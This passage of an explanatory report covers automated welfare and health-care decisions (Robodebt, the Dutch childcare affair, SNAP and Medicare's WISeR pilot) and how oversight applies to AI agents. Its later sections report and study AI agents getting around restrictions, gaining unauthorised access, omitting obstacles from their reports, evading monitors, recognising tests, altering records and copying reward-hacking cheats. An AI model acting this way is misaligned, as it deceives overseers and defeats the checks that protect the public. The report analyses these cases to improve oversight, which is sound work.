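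Appeals failed as a check for a different reason. People who appealed often won, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal's first tier rejected averaging in numerous cases. But the tribunal did not publish those decisions, and each one bound the department only in that case, so the department could cancel one person's debt and keep using averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal its losses to the tribunal's higher tier, where a ruling would have been public.

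The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read a key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions a year per staff member.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017. His office did not seek outside legal advice and left its concerns about the scheme's legality out of its report. The commission found that the report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", as The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports. The department could then point critics to an independent investigation. The department stopped raising debts from averages alone only in November 2019, shortly before the government conceded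 a test case in the Federal Court.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

Software had a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checked whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013, a model trained on past cases gave each application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no explanation of the score, so they could not tell a sound reason for suspicion from a prejudiced one.

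The worst harm came from how officials at the tax authority then applied the law. They read it as all or nothing, so parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of their own share had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials also put many families under suspicion without using the model, by stopping payments to all the customers of a childcare agency they suspected of fraud.

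A parliamentary inquiry published its report on the affair, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. It blamed the tax authority, the courts, and parliament, which had passed the harsh law. Parents appealed, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so their appeals did not correct the error. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for more than 200 families whose payments had stopped. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised her superiors that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Neither had much effect for two years. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

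In Australia's Robodebt case, the tribunal was right, but the department ignored it. The Dutch court made the same mistake as the tax authority. Better software would have prevented most of Robodebt but only part of the Dutch affair.

### Looking for errors in food assistance

American states are now buying AI to find mistakes in food assistance before they have to start sharing the cost of benefits. The US Department of Agriculture is still the principal, and the states are still its agents. The software adds a check on caseworkers' decisions, looking for errors before state and federal reviewers examine their samples.

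Michigan's system, MiCARA, reviews cases before caseworkers approve them. A senior official told state senators in March 2026 that it had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that about 1,500 of these reviews had caught more than $150,000 of potential errors, or about $100 each. Nevada spent about $1 million on software that gives each case a risk score. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports the vendor's claim that the software helped staff find $130,000 of overpayments a month in its first two months. At that rate it would pay for itself in about eight months, if the overpayments are real and staff would not have found them anyway. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product.

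Michigan has not disclosed how often its system flags a correct case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 draft decisions contain errors, and a tool flags 80 of them but also flags 90 of the 900 correct decisions. Caseworkers who followed every flag would remove 80 errors and create 90 new ones.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the state for evidence that the tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English. It points out that the state has a financial incentive to refuse benefits wrongly. Michigan says the caseworker remains responsible for every decision, and Nevada says its software has not caused any wrongful refusals or delays.

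Michigan has reason to be careful, because an earlier state system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, it found that 93% did not involve fraud. Checking ten of them by hand would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

The results of Florida's AI contract are not yet known, because the state signed it on 11 September 2026 and the latest error figures cover only the months up to May. WLRN suggests that the state's effort to reduce errors has backfired, because its error rate has risen, but that rise came before the contract.

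### Paying technology companies to review treatment

Medicare lets technology companies make some of the decisions themselves. In six states, its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. It began in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. The principal is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the companies are its agents, and doctors and patients are the clients.

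A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company's decision normally determines whether Medicare's regional contractor pays the claim. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating the pilot to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance.

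The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, while the regional contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews. This gives the companies a reason to refuse too much, which CMS tries to counter with several safeguards. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists them:

- A clinician must review every refusal, although software can approve a request alone.
- Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense.
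- A company loses its payment for a refusal if an appeal against the denied claim succeeds.
- CMS audits decisions, cuts the pay of companies that score badly for quality and can remove them from the pilot.

The digital-rights group EFF, which sued CMS for records about the pilot, found that low quality scores cut a company's pay by only 5–10%. If each refusal is worth the same amount, a company that loses 10% of its pay can make up for it with about 11% more refusals. Removal from the pilot would be a much stronger penalty, provided CMS had another company ready to take over.

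Appeals also leave a gap, because patients can appeal only against a denied claim, and doctors cannot submit a claim until they have provided the treatment. If the company refuses approval and the patient goes without treatment, there is no denied claim to appeal against, and the company keeps its share of the saving. Appeals therefore work best for patients whose doctors will treat them at the risk of not being paid.

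The pilot has reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states and the other targeted services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which strengthens the case that the reviews caused the fall. Neprash said the study could not yet show whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. To find out, CMS could have independent doctors examine a random sample of refused requests and follow what happened to the patients.

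Delays are better documented. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS wrote to four of the six companies in the first three months about backlogs, missing letters or questionable patterns of refusals. One had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start, and one said that its technical problems had not affected clinical reviews.

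The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete. Records that EFF obtained show that the company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Until then, the pilot could be too lax in Ohio while being too slow in other states.

CMS's letters show that it monitors its agents, but they are public only because EFF sued. Congress is divided over the pilot. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but a month earlier a Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on funding it. The stopgap law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026. If the pilot continues, CMS may add more treatments. A 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among the possibilities.

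### Plans for AI agents

These tools each review one kind of case. AI agents, which take actions over several steps using the tools or permissions they are given, could handle a whole case. The US Social Security Administration's chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, said in June 2026 that agents were ready for the agency's work, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. He also warned that they can do unexpected things, and wanted staff to test them from the start, keep sampling their work once they are in use, and watch for members of the public who try to hijack an agent with hidden instructions.

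The agency would be the principal, its employees and the AI agents would be the agents, and the staff who test and sample would be the checkers. So far, employees use an AI tool that answers policy questions and links to the original text. They can check that text before acting on an answer, but checking will be harder when an AI agent acts itself.

The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan to run half of its government services on AI agents. The government is the principal, and both the ministries and their AI agents act for it. A target of this kind rewards ministries for moving services over quickly but doesn't measure whether the decisions are accurate, which is the kind of problem Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about. A ministry with a target to meet is also a poor judge of its own AI agents, so the government would need an outside checker.

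For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency to examine whether public bodies are ready to supervise agentic AI. Specialist units for data protection or cybersecurity approved digital projects at particular moments, such as when a project began or used a new kind of data, and supervision largely stopped after approval. These units could veto a project, and some teams scaled back their plans before asking for approval. Only one official described a body in their own organisation with formal authority over AI.

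One-off approval suits software that does the same thing every day. An AI agent may use a different database or tool in each case, so the specialists who approve it in January may know little about what it is doing in June. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that departments that use AI agents must supervise them continuously, with some central oversight. But those departments are short of time and digital skills, and staff who work with an agent every day may start to defer to it.

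The six officials had all taken a course that Schmitz coordinated, so they may be unusually interested in AI. They were also describing ordinary digital projects, and the researchers inferred the need for continuous supervision. That inference is reasonable and matches Peltier's advice to keep sampling.

### Does a human signature help?

Michigan and Medicare both rely on a person to approve what the software recommends, but such people sometimes change very little. From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule it, but AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2019 that they questioned fewer than one in 100 of its decisions. At the private American insurer Cigna, doctors signed off refusals that software had prepared. ProPublica found in 2023 that they had refused more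 than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

WISeR's figures from Texas look better. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the company there approves about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after a physician's review. About 22 of every 38 requests that did not pass at first were therefore approved later. Some of them probably succeeded because the patient's doctor sent a missing document, so the figure does not show how often the reviewers disagreed with the software.

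The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where software gave each call a risk score. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they did not know about the fault. Staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could judge the risk themselves, whereas Cigna's doctors could hardly have formed an opinion in 1.2 seconds.

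A low rate of disagreement does not prove that reviewers are careless, as with PIP's case managers, because the software may usually be right. What matters is how many of its errors they catch. If the software is wrong in a share e of cases, reviewers properly examine a share a, and they spot a share q of the errors in those, the error rate after review is

e(1 − a·q)

Suppose software decides 5% of cases wrongly, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the cases they examine. If they examine every case, the error rate falls to 1%. If they sign every case but examine only one in ten, it falls only to 4.6%. An agency could measure the share of all errors that reviewers catch by planting files with known errors, much as Rahman proposed for human monitors. It should plant wrongful approvals too, since a rule like WISeR's sends only refusals to a person.

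### Permissions, logs, responsibility and appeals

Since reviewers will miss some errors, an agency can also limit what the software may do alone. Robodebt's software could raise a debt when someone did not reply. If it could only have asked for payslips and passed the case to an official, the faulty average would have caused many unnecessary letters but far fewer false debts. Letting software approve claims but not refuse them, as WISeR does, similarly protects clients. This also makes fraud easier if people learn what the software will approve, so the agency has to audit some approvals.

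Schmitz and colleagues want tools that log what an AI agent does and which other systems it uses. To be good evidence, the log should be out of reach of both the agent and the department that runs it. Wisconsin's food-assistance officials left information out of the files they sent to federal reviewers, and a department with a failing AI agent might be tempted to do the same. The log should include the evidence the agent had, the version of the rules it applied, its recommendation and any change by a human reviewer. An auditor could then rerun old cases and see how often reviewers disagreed with the agent. According to the German interviews, many public bodies still do part of the work on paper or in old systems, which such a log would not cover.

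Somebody also has to be responsible for the rules. In Robodebt, one department had the legal advice while another built the system. A government could require a named official to certify that a system's rules follow the law, and to read every ruling against them. That official may face the same pressure as the staff who pushed Robodebt forward, which is a reason to add an outside checker. The royal commission recommended a body to monitor automated decisions across government, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports.

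People can use an appeal only if they know that software was involved and what evidence it relied on. An agency could also suspend collection until it has decided the appeal, because some people cannot afford to pay in the meantime. More than 1,000 of the people MiDAS accused declared bankruptcy. When an appeal succeeds because a rule is wrong, the agency should search its records for everyone else to whom it applied the same rule. Software makes that search easy, and in Australia it would have given the agency reason to stop the whole scheme after one tribunal ruling.

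## Which checks carry over to AI agents

Governments developed audits, appeals and bonuses to manage people and organisations. An AI agent has no salary or career to protect, so scholars disagree about how far the theory behind these checks applies to it.

### The dispute over agency theory

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract. No contract covers every situation, because people cannot foresee everything, writing it all down costs too much, and courts cannot verify some facts. Designers face similar limits when they choose a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. The paper concludes that such gaps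 are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

Law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. A worker paid for each box carried across a room will walk round a vase in the way, even if the contract does not mention vases, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. The example fits systems with hand-written rewards better than today's AI agents, which have learned a great deal about ordinary expectations from human writing but can still break rules they know.

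Some people fear that AI agents will gradually take control because humans cannot supervise them. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), objected that this does not fit the large economic literature on agency failures, where the losses are usually modest. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, replied that the literature is little help either way. Nearly all its models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out nasty surprises. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and noted that small changes in a model's assumptions can overturn its results. Hanson answered that critics could say the same of any theory, and that those who think AI is radically different should have to make the case.

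*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) doubts that incentives and penalties will work. Money does not influence an AI agent unless someone programs the agent to seek it, which would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) proposes keeping the vocabulary of principal-agent theory but dropping its assumption that the agent has interests of its own.

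Other researchers think the theory fits better than this. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that AI agents hold information their supervisors cannot see, and that in tests some models have covertly pursued goals nobody gave them. Google DeepMind's Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, take a middle position. They think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect the problem to change once agents act for many people and organisations.

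A public programme can use much of the theory without settling this dispute, because an agent's actions can diverge from the programme's aims for any reason. Checks that limit or measure this divergence can work even on an agent with no motives, but those that threaten the agent with a loss have to act on the people and companies behind the agent.

### What changes when the agent is software

In the deterrence condition, p·q·F ≥ g, the penalty F is close to zero for the AI agent itself. Its supplier can still lose a contract, and the official who deploys it can still lose their job.

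Copies of an AI agent share the same faults, but the principal can keep a complete log of what each copy did, which no ministry has for its human assessors.

A ministry can also run the same case through an agent many times. Suppose it runs one benefit claim 100 times and the agent approves it 70 times. The outcome depends partly on chance, and the ministry should send such claims to a person. If the ministry then changes only the claimant's nationality and approvals fall to 40, it has direct evidence of discrimination. Officials in the Dutch childcare affair could not test a human colleague this way. Reruns do not reveal an error that the agent makes every time, because the answers all agree.

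### Limits on discretion

Limits on discretion carry over well because they do not rely on the agent's motives. The delegation model needs only the size of the agent's bias. Software can also enforce limits that a human official could ignore, for example by blocking an AI agent from paying more than £8,000. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives some formal support for limits by proving that handing over every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment. Handing over only particular kinds can make sense with moderate misalignment, if the AI system is accurate enough or can do enough that people cannot.

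Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a principal decide which tasks to hand over by asking how easily it can verify and undo the result. A ministry can easily correct a draft letter, but it cannot undo the harm to a family that goes without benefits for a month. The ministry could therefore give an agent wide discretion over drafts but no discretion to stop payments.

Baum and colleagues propose that the principal of an AI agent specify beforehand what the agent may do and when it must hand a decision back, then inspect the log and revise the limits. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while a periodic look at overall patterns could come too late to stop it from revealing a confidence.

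Checks that rely on an agent stopping when it meets a limit do not carry over to AI agents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model got around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

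Technical limits can also fail because people set them up badly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online. The tests show that a principal should test its barriers as well as its agents, although cybersecurity tests are a poor guide to how often an agent would do this in an office.

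Another safeguard resembles an approval threshold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When the software flags an attempt, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a human.

### When the agent may be misaligned

The delegation model assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI system that may be perfectly aligned or determined to do harm. Their example is a risky medical treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The principal knows from past data how many patients need treatment, but not which ones. It gives the AI system extra facts about the patients, and the system reports how those facts relate to need. The principal then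 treats every group in which at least half the patients need treatment, according to the report.

The report must agree with the past data, or the principal would know it was false. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 patients need treatment, and that the principal supplies a fact that singles out 100 patients. The result can range from +100, if all 100 need treatment, to −100, if none do but the system reports that they all do. The system cannot get the other 900 treated, because it would have to report that at least 450 of them need treatment when the known total is 250. The principal can therefore cap the harm by choosing how many patients the system can single out.

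Let α be the probability that the system is misaligned, and n the number of patients it can single out. Taking the best case for an aligned system and the worst case for a misaligned one, the expected result is

(1 − α)·n − α·n = (1 − 2α)·n

The principal should let the system single out as many patients as need treatment, here 250, if α is below 50%, and should supply no extra facts if α is above 50%. The cut-off depends on the stakes, and would fall to 10% if a wrong treatment did nine times as much harm as a right one did good.

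A misaligned system has more room to lie when needs are evenly balanced. Suppose the principal knows that 400 of the 1,000 patients need treatment, and the system can single out 400. It can report that none of those 400 need treatment and that two-thirds of the other 600 do, which matches the known total. If in fact all of the 400 need treatment and none of the 600 do, the principal will treat 600 people who do not need it. Letting the system single out slightly fewer than 200 patients prevents this. To get the rest treated, it would have to claim that more than 400 of them need treatment, which exceeds the known total. The table gives the expected result per 1,000 patients.

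| Probability of misalignment | System can single out 400 | System can single out just under 200 | No extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +200 | +120 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | +40 | 0 |
| 60% | −200 | −40 | 0 |

The smaller group is the best choice when α is between a third and a half, but nobody can estimate α that precisely for a real AI system. The cut-offs are also cautious, because they are based on a system that knows the truth and lies as harmfully as possible, and most faults would do less damage. Still, the model gives a ministry a practical way to start using an unproven AI agent, by limiting the number of decisions the agent can change and checking its reports against totals the ministry already knows.

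### Random audits and complete logs

Audits can still measure how well an AI agent performs, but they lose most of their value as a deterrent because the agent, unlike Indonesia's village officials, has nothing to fear from them. The benefit therefore has to come from finding and fixing faults.

Random audits find a fault more easily when every copy of an AI agent shares it. If a fault affects a share f of cases, the chance that n random audits miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a fault in 1% of cases, 300 audits have a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. Correcting the fault then improves every copy, whereas retraining a careless human assessor improves only that assessor's work.

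Finding rare faults requires searching the full log. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 records, according to Axios. If each incident appeared in a single record, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. People cannot read that many records. Kolt expects principals to use other AI systems as monitors, although these may have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch.

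Auditors also need to check more than the agent's own account of its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in the company's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. A case manager who reads only the agent's summary of a benefit claim might never learn that it could not open the medical report, but the log of its actions would show this.

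Courts also review expert agencies whose decisions they cannot fully judge. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that American courts instead check whether an agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons. He proposes the same checks for AI systems that help to govern AI, and hopes that researchers can verify a model's reasons better than a court can verify an official's. In some of OpenAI's tests, however, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so that hope now looks less secure. A record of which files an agent opened is firmer evidence than its own explanation of its decision.

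### Judging the agent by its uncorrected work

A ministry will probably begin by having people correct an AI agent's decisions, and then give it more freedom as the results improve. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, warns that good reviewers can make a poor agent look ready for this. He calls the problem masking. If the agent alone is right in a share s of cases and reviewers catch a share c of its errors, the share of correct final decisions is

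s + (1 − s)·c

Suppose an agent gets 667 of 1,000 decisions right and reviewers catch 70% of the 333 errors. The final decisions are then 90% correct, which makes the agent look 35% more accurate than it is. If the ministry took that 90% as proof of the agent's competence and removed the reviewers, accuracy would fall to 67%. The agent could also get worse without anyone noticing. If it got only half its decisions right but reviewers caught 80% of the errors, the final figure would still be 90%.

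Azevedo therefore argues that a principal should base an agent's authority on how well it performs before reviewers correct its work. To measure this, a ministry has to keep the agent's original decisions and independently check a random sample of them, including some that reviewers approved. Counting corrections alone would reveal only 233 of the 333 errors in the example.

The same figures determine how much review an agent needs. For a target accuracy t, reviewers must examine at least this share of decisions:

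(t − s)/[(1 − s)·c]

If the agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the decisions they examine, they must examine about 85% of decisions to reach a target of 80% accuracy, so the agent saves little work. Azevedo tested the wider theory on simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, so it lacks field evidence, but the case for recording the agent's performance before correction depends only on this arithmetic.

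### Independent checkers

An AI checker does not need to please a client to earn a living, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did under the old system, and the formula for outbidding a bribe is useless when neither side wants money. But agents can collude for other reasons, much as Crozier's foremen protected workers they saw every day. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents that altered records or mislabelled a transcript, and the motives studied there include protecting another model.

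A more ordinary danger is that the checker misses the same errors as the agent. Suppose a model detects 80% of errors, and 10% of errors are of a kind that no copy of it can detect. Adding a second copy raises detection only to 89%, compared with 96% for two equally accurate, independent checkers, and no number of copies can exceed 90%. A ministry should therefore get its checker from a different developer, although models that learned from similar text may still miss some of the same errors.

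Even a good checker may not stop bad conduct from spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents (each working session counted as one agent). Most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Its instructions were not to bypass the tests or write code to fit them, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. In the team versions, agents could also read their teammates' code, which was usually labelled as accepted or not accepted by the system.

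| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by an AI checker, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The AI checker approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated, probably because it showed them code that would pass. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record might prevent this, but Vaid did not test it.

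Vaid also planted a cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Not all of this was imitation, since in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

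These tasks put unusual pressure on the agents, because honest work always failed. Their situation was closer to that of an official with an impossible target than one processing a routine benefit claim. But the experiments suggest an easy way to rotate agents. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Human inspectors take their local knowledge with them when they move, but a ministry can start a new AI session for every case and give it the notes it needs.

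### Planted cases

Cases with known answers are easier to plant for AI agents than for human inspectors. A ministry can copy thousands of old files, insert errors and have the agent assess them all overnight. An AI agent does not need Rahman's reward for the effort of checking, so the planted cases serve only to measure how well it checks. The measurement is accurate only if the agent cannot tell planted cases from real ones.

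This premise is weakening. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. According to the Indian broker Upstox, Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic did not think this had hidden important problems, because it had also studied the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot use.

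Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a share v of real cases, but recognises a share t of planted test cases and follows the rule in all of those. The violation rate measured in the tests will be (1 − t)·v. If v is 10% and t is 60%, the measured rate is 4%. A ministry can look for such a gap by also auditing real cases. If it finds violations in 10% of real cases but only 4% of similar planted ones, the planted cases are probably too easy to recognise.

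Recognising tests would matter less if the agent could never be sure that a case was real. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which the principal never reveals which tasks are tests. If the AI system has an imperfect memory and the principal can run enough tests, the principal gets the best possible outcome, because a misaligned system either slips up in a test or behaves well throughout to avoid detection. For a ministry, this favours planting test cases in the agent's normal workload over holding a separate examination before it starts.

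### Complaints and warnings

Complaints can serve as a check on AI agents too, but they still tend to miss wrongful awards, because clients have the same knowledge and motives whether the agent is human or AI. One complaint can be more useful, though, since it may expose a fault in every copy of the agent. Caputo also recommends letting the public comment before an AI system's rules take effect, as American agencies must do for many of their own rules, because the people affected often have local knowledge.

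Prendergast's officials approved doubtful claims because they feared an investigation. An AI agent has no such fear, so this distortion should disappear unless its developer trains it to minimise complaints.

AI agents can also warn each other, and Vaid found that the timing matters. When the record did not show that the system had accepted a cheat, 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat. When the record did show this, 82% cheated after the same warning. Repeating the warning helped in teams with an unlabelled cheat, where 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. A ministry that wants its AI agents to warn of cheating should therefore withhold approval of work until someone has dealt with the warnings.

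### Payment by results

Developers reward an AI agent during training rather than with money, and the multitask problem applies to that reward too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car. Courtesy to other drivers is hard to measure, so the designer may need to weaken the reward for speed, which is easy to measure. Penalties in training can also backfire. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which models trained with a monitor on their reasoning kept cheating but stopped revealing that they intended to.

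A target can distort an AI agent's work even without a reward. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents saw an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. A benefits agency could judge an AI agent by reassessing a random sample of claims, without telling it that a low recorded error rate counts as success.

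Ordinary bonuses and targets still affect the people who instruct AI agents. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025), people reported die rolls for money. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could delegate the reporting by giving a machine a general goal, ranging from accuracy to profit, fewer than one in six were honest. AI models were also far more likely than human agents to follow fully dishonest instructions.

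Staff in a public programme may notice and record improper instructions, and replacing them with AI agents can remove this unplanned check. Some of Wisconsin's food-assistance staff wrote down the consultants' instructions because they thought them improper, but an AI agent might have just followed them. A manager under pressure to lower a state's error rate might get false figures without asking for them, by telling an agent to "minimise recorded errors". The log should therefore include what people told the agent to do, and auditors should read it.

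### Selection

Selecting AI agents is easier in one respect, because a ministry that tests one copy learns about all of them. There is also no turnover from resignations, as there is among PIP assessors. But if the supplier replaces the model with a new version, the ministry has to test again.

A model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. GPT-5.6 Luna looked fairly reliable when it worked alone and very unreliable once it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see such a cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because Hu and colleagues found in another 2026 study that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A ministry should test each model with the same tools, records and other agents it will have in use.

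Human applicants can signal their quality, for example by earning a qualification that a weaker candidate would find too difficult. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI agent's willingness to ask for human input might be a similar signal, because an aligned agent loses little if a person overrules it, while a misaligned one loses more. They warn that a misaligned agent could ask only about harmless decisions, so the principal would have to consider what the agent asks about as well as how often.

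Using the single best model for every case also carries a risk, because any fault in it will affect every client. A ministry with 200,000 claims a year could give a random 5% of them, or 10,000 claims, to a different developer's model. A gap of more than about one percentage point between the two models' award rates would then be unlikely to be due to chance. Auditors could not tell from the gap alone which model was wrong, but they would know to examine the two models' award decisions.
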